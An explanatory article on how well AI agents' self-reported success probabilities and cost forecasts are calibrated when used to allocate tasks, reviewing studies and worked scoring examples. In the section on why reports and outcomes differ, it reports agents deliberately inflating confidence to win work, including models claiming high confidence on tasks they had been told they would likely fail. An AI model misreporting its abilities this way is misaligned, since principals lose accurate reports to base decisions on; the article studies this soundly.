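# Calibration of AI agents' self-reported cost and success estimates in multi-agent task allocation

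## How agents' own estimates decide who gets the work

Multi-agent task allocation means deciding which of several agents should do a task. The agents here are AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a software bug. One way to decide is to ask each agent, before the work starts, how likely it is to succeed and what the attempt will cost. The principal, which is the person or program assigning the task, compares these self-reports and picks an agent. A good choice depends on accurate self-reports, but an agent may misjudge itself or exaggerate to get the work.

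### The allocation cycle

In allocation by self-report, the principal announces a task, and each agent that could take it inspects the task and sends back an estimate. The principal ranks the estimates by some rule and gives the task to one agent, which does the work. Someone then checks the result, for instance by running a test suite if the task is a software repair. Some tasks are hard to check, so nobody learns whether the winning estimate was accurate.

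The pattern predates language models. Smith (1980) described it in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of cooperating computers. A computer with a task acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the contents of a valid bid and a deadline. Idle computers bid, the manager awards the contract, and the contractor reports back. If the contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again, and a manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the bidding. In Smith's example, a network of sensors for mapping vehicle traffic, a bid consisted of the bidder's position and the names and types of its sensors, which are facts a computer can look up about itself, and did not include a probability of success.

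Language-model agents follow the same steps, but their bids contain different information. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) describes a version in which each bid gives the agent's confidence, estimated cost and estimated time. Roitman adds that these models are often overconfident, so a principal should weigh an agent's past success on similar tasks as well as its stated confidence. *COALESCE* (2025), a proposal for outsourcing tasks among agents, attributes the difficulty to the skills themselves, which are hard to quantify and do not produce the same result every time.

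Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, ran the whole cycle with six models on 50 software repairs. Each model had 90 seconds to submit an asking price, a probability of success and an expected completion time. The program in charge then computed a score for each bidder:

score = p × (utility − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

Here p is the stated probability, utility is the value of a finished task (90 internal credits), and ask is the payment the agent requests for succeeding. The penalty for failure grew with p. The task went to the bidder with the highest positive score. That agent had 900 seconds to produce a single patch, and if the patch failed the tests, the next eligible bidder got one try. The stated time was used only to break ties.

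*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system in which models report only their confidence, since their prices and speeds are already known. A planner splits a question into parts, and every candidate model states its confidence for each part. The system corrects these confidences, subtracts a weighted penalty for price and slowness, and gives each part to the model with the highest resulting score. It updates its correction where unit tests or a verifier can supply outcomes, and otherwise keeps the initial one.

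### Why a principal would ask

A self-report can cover the chance of success, the cost and the time. Cost may be in money or in tokens, the small chunks of text that developers use to measure and bill a model's work. Many systems try to predict all three without asking the agents. Zhou and colleagues compare their auction with learned routers, programs that learn from past results which model suits which query. In *IEMAS* (2026), a design for matching clients with agents, the platform maintains its own model for predicting cost, performance and latency and uses it before the auction runs. Asking the agents also adds queries. An auction over 20 parts with five eligible agents for each needs 100 extra queries before any work begins.

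Fradkin and Krishnan give two reasons why agents can have private information to report, even though there are only a few leading models and a principal can watch them all. First, even someone who knows a model well cannot fully predict whether it will finish a particular task or how many tokens it will use. Second, an agent also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget, and any data its operator has supplied. The scaffold can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 37 of the 50 repairs in a scaffold where it could run the tests and revise its work, but only 24 in a scaffold that accepted one unrevised patch per attempt, even with a second attempt allowed. A principal who knows only that an agent runs on GPT-5.2 does not know which scaffold it uses, but the agent's operator does.

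This case for asking agents for estimates holds only if the estimates contain information the principal lacks. An agent that repeats its published average adds nothing. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that even modest extra information about the task can make bidding better than a fixed assignment.

### Measuring a forecast

Calibration and discrimination both matter here, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. If it states 80% for each of ten tasks, it should complete about eight of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. An agent that states 40% before every task it completes and 30% before every task it fails discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

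The usual measures are easiest to follow with a small invented example. An agent attempts ten tasks and completes six, so its base rate, the share of all tasks it completes, is 0.6. Three forecasters predict the ten results. The flat forecaster gives every task a 0.6 chance of success. The sorting forecaster gives five tasks a 0.8 chance, and four of them succeed. It gives the other five a 0.4 chance, and two succeed. The inflated forecaster sorts the tasks into the same two groups but gives them chances of 0.95 and 0.85.

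To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of calibration, the evaluator groups similar forecasts, often into ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between the average stated probability and the success rate in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The inflated forecaster's gaps are 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 and 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so its ECE is 0.30. The other two forecasters have no gaps, so their ECE is 0.

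AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn success had a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The sorting forecaster gave the success a higher probability than the failure in 12 pairs, the same probability in 10, and a lower one in 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. The flat forecaster ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) explicitly gives ties half credit, but the formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only pairs where the success has the higher probability and, taken literally, would give the flat forecaster zero.

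The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the task succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so in their results higher is better.)

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
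|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sorting | 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Inflated | 0.95 for five, 0.85 for five | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

An agent that states its average success rate for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to give it. Suppose two agents each complete six of ten tasks, one the first six and the other the last six, and both estimate a 0.6 chance of success on every task. The principal can only choose between them at random, which yields six finished tasks on average. If the estimates had distinguished the tasks each agent could complete from those it couldn't, the principal could have had all ten finished. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with a code-reviewing agent that assigns about 70% confidence to every fault it flags, whether real or spurious.

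The Brier score still ranks the flat forecaster above the inflated one, which seems the wrong order for a principal with a record of past results. A fixed rule that changed 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.85 to 0.4 would make the inflated forecaster identical to the sorting one. No such rule can help the flat forecaster, because it gives every task the same number. Discrimination is therefore worth examining separately, as well as through a combined score.

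Discrimination without calibration is enough for some purposes. For example, a principal with one agent can give it the half of the tasks on which it is most confident and send the rest to people, however high or low its estimates are. Discrimination alone is not enough for choosing between agents, because one agent's 0.9 has to represent the same chance of success as another's.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong winner

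Suppose a task is worth 100 to the principal, who pays for the attempt whether or not it succeeds. Agent A costs 10 and states a 0.9 chance of success, but its true chance is 0.6. Agent B costs 20 and correctly states a 0.8 chance. The principal calculates each agent's expected surplus by multiplying the stated probability by the task's value and subtracting the agent's cost.

| | Cost | Stated chance | True chance | Declared surplus | True surplus |
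|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80 | 50 |
| Agent B | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60 | 60 |

A wins because it declares a surplus of 80, while B declares 60. The principal therefore expects 80 but gets 50 on average. B would have been the better choice, but it would have yielded 60, so choosing A loses the principal only 10.

The task goes to the wrong agent when the agents' errors differ by enough to reverse the order of their true surpluses. A beats B when it states a chance of success above 0.7, so if it stated 0.69, it would be overconfident by nine points but do no harm. Errors that the agents share also tend to cancel. If both overstated their chances by 0.2, A would declare 70 and B 80, and the task would go to the right agent. Errors about cost work in the same way. If A correctly stated a 0.8 chance of success, but its attempt cost 25 instead of the stated 10, it would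 win by 70 to 60 and deliver 55.

### Why a report and an outcome differ

Suppose A states 0.9, gets the task and fails. There are three possible reasons, and more than one may be at work. Let r be the probability that the agent states, q the probability it would state if nothing depended on the answer, p its true chance on that task, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

y − r = (y − p) + (p − q) + (q − r)

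The term y − p is due to chance. An agent with a true chance of 0.6 fails four times in ten, so a failure is no evidence that its estimate of 0.6 was wrong. Results vary between runs of the same agent on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, turning off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again. Fradkin and Krishnan's market completed 29 of the 50 repairs the first time and 23 when they repeated it under nominally identical conditions. Costs also vary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest on the same coding problem. Even a perfect forecast of the average cost would therefore be far off for many single runs.

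Sincere error, the term p − q, occurs when the agent's best estimate is wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro put its chances of success at 99% on average before starting a set of software tasks, but completed only 22% of them. A change of scaffold can also cause this kind of error. A GPT-5.2 agent that had learned its success rate in the better of the two MarketBench scaffolds would overestimate its success rate in the other by 26 percentage points.

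The term q − r represents deliberate misreporting. Misreporting counts as deliberate if the agent gives a higher number when a high number wins the work than when nothing depends on it, which need not imply anything about the model's inner life. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent can do this even if its underlying estimate is well calibrated.

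In ordinary use, a principal sees only the agent's report r and the outcome y. Over many tasks chance averages out, and the record shows the sum of sincere error and exaggeration but not how much each contributes. Agent A's surplus of 0.3 could be all sincere error (its actual belief q is 0.9) or all exaggeration (q is 0.6), and the record would look the same. Separating the two takes an experiment that fixes q. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues hold a model's answer and evidence constant, then have it report its confidence again under different payoff rules, including a neutral one that measures how much the number changes through repetition alone. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell the model its true chance of success, which removes sincere error. Given an incentive to win the work, the model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had just learned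 it would probably fail.

The two parts of the gap need different remedies. A payment that rewards honesty can change only q − r. If A sincerely believes 0.9, it will still report 0.9. Recalibration, which adjusts an agent's stated probabilities by a rule fitted to its past forecasts and outcomes, can correct the whole gap between r and p, whatever its cause, but only while the gap stays the same. An agent that exaggerates to win work has a reason to exaggerate more once the principal starts marking its reports down.

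## Experiments on forecasts of success

An experimenter can measure sincere error by asking an agent for a forecast when it gains nothing from a high estimate, letting it attempt the task, and comparing the forecast with the result. Two groups have done this extensively with programming tasks, where a test suite determines whether the attempt succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues varied the timing and wording of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compared short tasks with long ones and let models decline tasks they expected to fail.

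### Before the work starts

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A typical change involves about four files and a hundred lines of code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 22%. The forecasts came from a second agent running on the same model. This agent could read the code and its history but could not run or change anything. Each model therefore forecast the success of another copy of itself, much as an agent does when it receives a call for bids in a fresh session.

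The table gives the forecasts made before the work and those made afterwards, either in an ordinary review or in one where the prompt told the agent to look for bugs.

| Model (tasks completed) | Forecast | Mean | AUROC (95% interval, where available) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
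| | After, bug search | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug search | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug search | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

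All nine Brier scores are worse than a constant forecast of each model's average success rate would have scored. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a forecast of 35% for every task would have scored 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Opus 4.5. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were at 70% or above, while only 11% of those for completed tasks were below 30%.

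The AUROC figures are much less certain. GPT-5.2-Codex had only 35 successes, and the interval for its forecasts before starting work runs from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.75, which would be quite useful. Gemini 3 Pro had 22 successes, and it gave nearly every task a forecast close to 100%, so there was little variation to rank the tasks by.

Barkan and colleagues used many more tasks in their first experiment, 1,140 short Python exercises from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They tested models from three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The prompt warned each model that it might have to solve the problem later and that failing would be very costly, then asked for only a percentage. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it so that they couldn't solve the exercise before forecasting.

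In forecasts made before the work, every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the exercises they would solve from those they would fail. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the exercises apart, although most of them were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend with capability.

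Forecasts made before the start can be only partly informative, because the outcome depends on both the task and how the particular attempt goes, and the agent can judge only the task in advance. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) measured these separately by comparing an agent's confidence between tasks and then between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and its confidence initially predicted success about as well as chance (AUROC 0.46 to 0.58 in three simulated environments). After training that rewarded accurate confidence, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. A principal assigning work needs the agent to distinguish between tasks.

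### During and after the work

A forecast made during the work comes too late for choosing an agent, but the principal could use it to decide when to stop an attempt and reassign the task. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent built on the same model read the unfinished run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and forecast whether it would succeed. The table shows the mean forecast at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

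| Model (tasks completed) | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Opus 4.5's. It fell just as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop doesn't show that the agents noticed when things were going badly. The average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Opus 4.5's confidence dropped slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38). A principal that stopped every run whose forecast had fallen sharply would have stopped runs that were going to succeed at least as often as runs that were going to fail. Gemini 3 Pro was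 the partial exception, since its AUROC rose as its confidence fell.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the working agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence then crept up on tasks they would fail as well, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually. Models with extended reasoning forecast no better than those without it, which surprised the researchers.

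Several differences between the experiments could explain why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, and told it in the prompt that its estimates mattered more than its repairs. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer, and suggested in the prompt that it look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed. Neither experiment supports a general rule that doubt during the work means failure.

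All three models sorted successes from failures slightly worse in the ordinary reviews, when they could see the finished patch, than before the work, when they had seen only the task and the code. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that they arise because a reviewer who sees a plausible patch stops thinking about what makes the task hard. One task concerned a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the solution required the exact name of an internal setting, which would be hard to find without an outside reference. The reviewing agent found the logic of the patch sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

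### Asking for faults

The bug-search prompt was meant to counter this by telling the reviewer to look for edge cases and gaps before giving a probability. Another patch that failed was a one-line addition to the book catalogue Open Library. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success, but the bug search gave it 25% because it found that a later step would drop the new field from the output.

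The prompt lowered confidence by an average of 12 to 15 points and gave each model its best ECE in the experiment, apart from a few of the mid-run checks. The share of failed patches given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The prompt also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most attempts fail, lower forecasts are automatically better calibrated, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the prompt had lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 or 12 points for both, so a principal could have had the same benefit by subtracting 12 points from every forecast made in an ordinary review. Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. With so few successes, chance could still account for the differences for these two models (p = 0.09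 and p = 0.18).

This prompt applies to finished work. The experiment did not test whether a similar instruction would improve a bid, which an agent makes before there is a patch to search for bugs.

### Second opinions

A principal could ask a different model to estimate success, since models may favour their own work. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, and it completed more tasks in the main experiment, so the 23-point gap in its reviews need not be favouritism. All four averages were too high. The models were also no better at telling successful patches from failed ones when they reviewed each other's work,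 with AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.55, though 25 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

Agreement between models was no better as a guide. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, all three models agreed before the work on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Since Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 99%, almost every agreement must have been a prediction of success. This rate is lower than any single model's success rate, which is expected if an agreement was right only when all three attempts passed. With the bug-search prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and 38% of those agreements were right, so the number of correct agreements rose from about 11 to about 17 per 100 tasks. Three confident bids may therefore reflect one shared mistake, which matters for groups that mix agents from different developers.

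### Calibrated but uninformative

Recalibration can nearly eliminate calibration error without improving discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews. This method passes every forecast through the same S-shaped curve, whose two constants are fitted to past outcomes. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but AUROC remained 0.58 because a rising curve cannot change the order of the forecasts.

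When tasks with high forecasts succeed barely more often than tasks with low ones, the curve that fits best is nearly flat. It moves almost every forecast to somewhere near 35%, the model's average success rate. That is well calibrated, for the same reason that the flat forecaster in the earlier example was. (An ECE as low as 0.01 probably means that the same 100 tasks served for both fitting and scoring. On 100 fresh tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about five points.)

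Suppose a principal has one agent, which completes 35% of tasks, and can give it only half of the tasks available. Suppose also that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. If the forecasts have an AUROC of 0.58 and the principal chooses the half with the higher forecasts, the agent will complete about 40% of those tasks, compared with 35% if the principal chooses at random. With an AUROC of 0.80, it would complete about 55%.

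Recalibration does help the principal choose between agents. If the principal had picked the agent with the highest forecast made before the work, nearly every task would have gone to Gemini 3 Pro, which forecast 99% but was the weakest of the three. Recalibration would have brought each model's forecasts close to its average success rate, with slightly more spread for Opus 4.5. The principal would then have sent most tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex and completed roughly 35% of them instead of 22%. It could have made the same improvement by looking up past success rates, without asking the agents for forecasts.

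Better discrimination sometimes comes with worse calibration. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, taking the higher of each model's forecasts from before and after the work gave GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but also their worst ECE. A principal should prefer these forecasts if it has enough past outcomes to fit a correction, but not if it has none.

### Faulty tests

All of this depends on the tests being correct, and many of the tests in SWE-bench Pro are not. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task description never mentioned. Others let incomplete solutions pass.

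A test that rejects a correct patch makes a well-founded forecast look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked noticeably better calibrated on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench after they removed 24 faulty tasks out of 50. Faulty tests could also have affected the results of Kaddour and colleagues, but they can't explain all of the overconfidence. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were faulty and, on the assumption most generous to the models, the tests had rejected a correct patch in every one. The true success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the 70%, 99% and 64% that the models forecast before the work, although most of the overconfidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 would disappear.

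The AUROCs are more sensitive to wrongly rejected patches, which are real successes counted as failures. These errors tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the models' forecasts may have separated successes from failures better than these figures suggest.

### Deciding which jobs to take

The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues had models act on their own forecasts. Each model received nine offers of coding contracts, one after another. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The model could see all earlier contracts, decisions and results, and its prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

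The researchers chose the tasks so that every model would succeed on half of the contracts. They used 271 exercises that all the models could solve and 193 that none could, and built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, the same as one that declines them all. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

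GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted far too many contracts but was down to about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Even so, every model's average forecast of success remained above 50%.

Little of the gain came from models getting better at telling contracts they would complete from ones they would fail. AUROC rose only slightly in most models and not at all in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead, the models turned down more contracts. A model that accepts nearly every contract makes no use of its ability to tell them apart, but it begins to earn money from the same forecasts once it declines the contracts it is least sure of.

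Were the decisions sensible, given the forecasts? To find out, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the profit w that the model had made so far. In each group they looked for the threshold p that best separated the forecasts of accepted contracts from those of declined ones. At the threshold, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

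where u is the value that the agent places on its total profit. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one by one. For example, if a model with no profit so far accepts only above 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −2.33. Its choices treat the loss of a dollar as 2.33 times as important as the gain of one. An agent that weighed gains and losses equally would have a threshold of 50%.

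Such a threshold correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions, and the calculated values always rose with profit, as they should for a rational agent. All the models were risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, and the models lost money because those forecasts were too high.

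The model gave its forecast and its decision in the same line of text, which weakens this test. Some consistency between them is expected, and a model could have picked a number to suit a decision it was going to make anyway. Still, the result is encouraging for a principal that makes the decisions itself, because it can correct the forecasts and apply its own threshold without also having to fix the agent's judgement.

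The design is less informative about choosing between agents, because Barkan and colleagues used only exercises that all the models solved or all failed. They left out the other 676 exercises in the benchmark, which some models solved and others did not, and the choice of agent makes a difference only on those exercises.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models in these two studies came out in late 2025, and success rates have changed a lot since then. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that kept forecasting about 73% for every task would have gone from badly overconfident to slightly underconfident over that period. Better calibration in newer models is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge.

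*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then estimate what percentage of the hidden tests their work had passed. These were estimates of a score, made after the work, not probabilities of success. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that had passed fewer than half of the tests. Anthropic's Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low. This may be because its average score was about 97%, so modest guesses were bound to be too low. On one of its rare failures, a reimplementation of the programming language PHP, Opus 5 guessed about 70% and scored 7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed about 70% and scored 14.5%.

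Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each for its confidence after it had finished a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors. GAIA is a set of research questions that require web browsing and file handling.

The best results are nevertheless clearly better than those on SWE-bench Pro. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a results page from the same project, lists an AUROC of 0.75. For GPT-5.5, Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives success rates of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks, with Brier scores that work out at 0.20 and 0.16. Always stating the average success rate would have scored 0.23 and 0.16, so GPT-5.5's confidence was more informative than a constant estimate on the first benchmark and about equal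 to one on the second. However, the agents made these estimates after finishing the work, and a principal choosing an agent needs them beforehand.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open-weight models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting, given only the task description. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were off by 22 and 38 points on the first benchmark and by 24 and 41 on the second. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2 completed 73% of those tasks, so a constant forecast of 73% would have scored 0.20 or better, beating the model's own forecasts.

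Two of their tasks show how this affects a principal choosing between a large and a small model. On one, which involved a model registry, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29. A principal relying on these forecasts would have chosen the right agent. On the other, a server that checks login tokens, both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If the principal had then chosen Qwen3.5-9B because it was cheaper, it would have paid for a failed attempt.

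## Experiments on forecasts of cost

To choose the cheaper of two agents, a principal needs to know what each attempt will cost. That mostly means forecasting how many tokens each agent will use, which depends on how the work goes. Forecasts of running time raise similar problems.

### Scoring a cost forecast

The Brier score and ECE apply to probabilities, so cost forecasts need other measures. The simplest is the ratio of forecast to actual cost. Averaging these ratios directly is misleading because ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, although the errors are equally large in opposite directions. Their logarithms cancel. The average of ln(forecast/actual) therefore shows the bias, and the average of |ln(forecast/actual)|, exponentiated, shows the typical error as a factor. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use a factor of this kind for running times.

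Many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it cannot show whether the forecasts are all too high or too low by the same factor. In this invented example, agents C and D would use the same number of tokens as each other on each of four tasks.

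| | Actual tokens | C's forecast | D's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| Task 2 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Task 3 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Task 4 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Correlation with actual | | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Typical error factor | | 4.0 | 1.35 |

C has the perfect correlation, but it forecasts a quarter of the true cost every time and would underbid D on all four tasks. A principal would overspend as a result, unless it had a record of C's past work and could multiply C's forecasts by four.

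Real models show the same pattern. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's estimates had the highest correlation with the actual times (0.55), but its median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.1. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had a correlation of only 0.18, but its median ratio was closer to 1, at 0.78.

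An agent can also state a range that it expects to contain the actual cost 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of actual costs that fall inside such ranges, and it should be about 90%. An agent can easily achieve that with very wide ranges, so the interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For 90% ranges, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the actual cost and the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better. If a task's actual cost is 700,000 tokens, a range of 200,000 to 500,000 scores 300,000 + 20 × 200,000 = 4.3 million, while a range of 100,000 to 900,000 scores 800,000.

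The principal should also specify whether it wants the median cost or the mean, because a few very expensive runs can raise the mean far above the median. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attempt 30 competition mathematics problems five times each at high reasoning effort. The median call cost $0.042, the mean was $0.080 and the most expensive call cost $0.587. Scoring by absolute error, in tokens or on a log scale, rewards an agent for forecasting the median, but a principal paying for many such calls would need to budget for the mean, which was nearly twice as high.

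### Forecasts before the work starts

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, by Bai, Huang and colleagues, contains the largest test of agents' own forecasts. They ran eight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each, in the OpenHands scaffold. In other runs on the same tasks, they told the same agents to inspect the repository, run existing tests if that helped, and forecast how many tokens a complete attempt would use, without fixing anything. Each agent forecast its input tokens (the text the model reads) and output tokens (the text it writes) separately, three times per task, after seeing one worked example.

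The forecasts were only loosely correlated with actual usage. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so a linear fit to those forecasts would explain about 15% of the variance in usage. For input tokens, the highest correlation was 0.38, for the open-weight model Kimi K2. Every other model forecast its input tokens less well than its output tokens.

All eight models underestimated their use of both input and output tokens. The bias was worst for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual usage ran into the millions. The worked example in the prompt might have caused the underestimates by suggesting a number, so Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment without it. Most models then stopped following the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed them, but their underestimates grew, and the correlations between their forecasts and actual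 usage fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Forecasting was also expensive for some models. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its forecast and Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%, but the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice what the task itself cost. If five similar agents each spent 32%, collecting their bids would cost more than doing the task. The two models that spent the most on forecasts did not make the most accurate ones.

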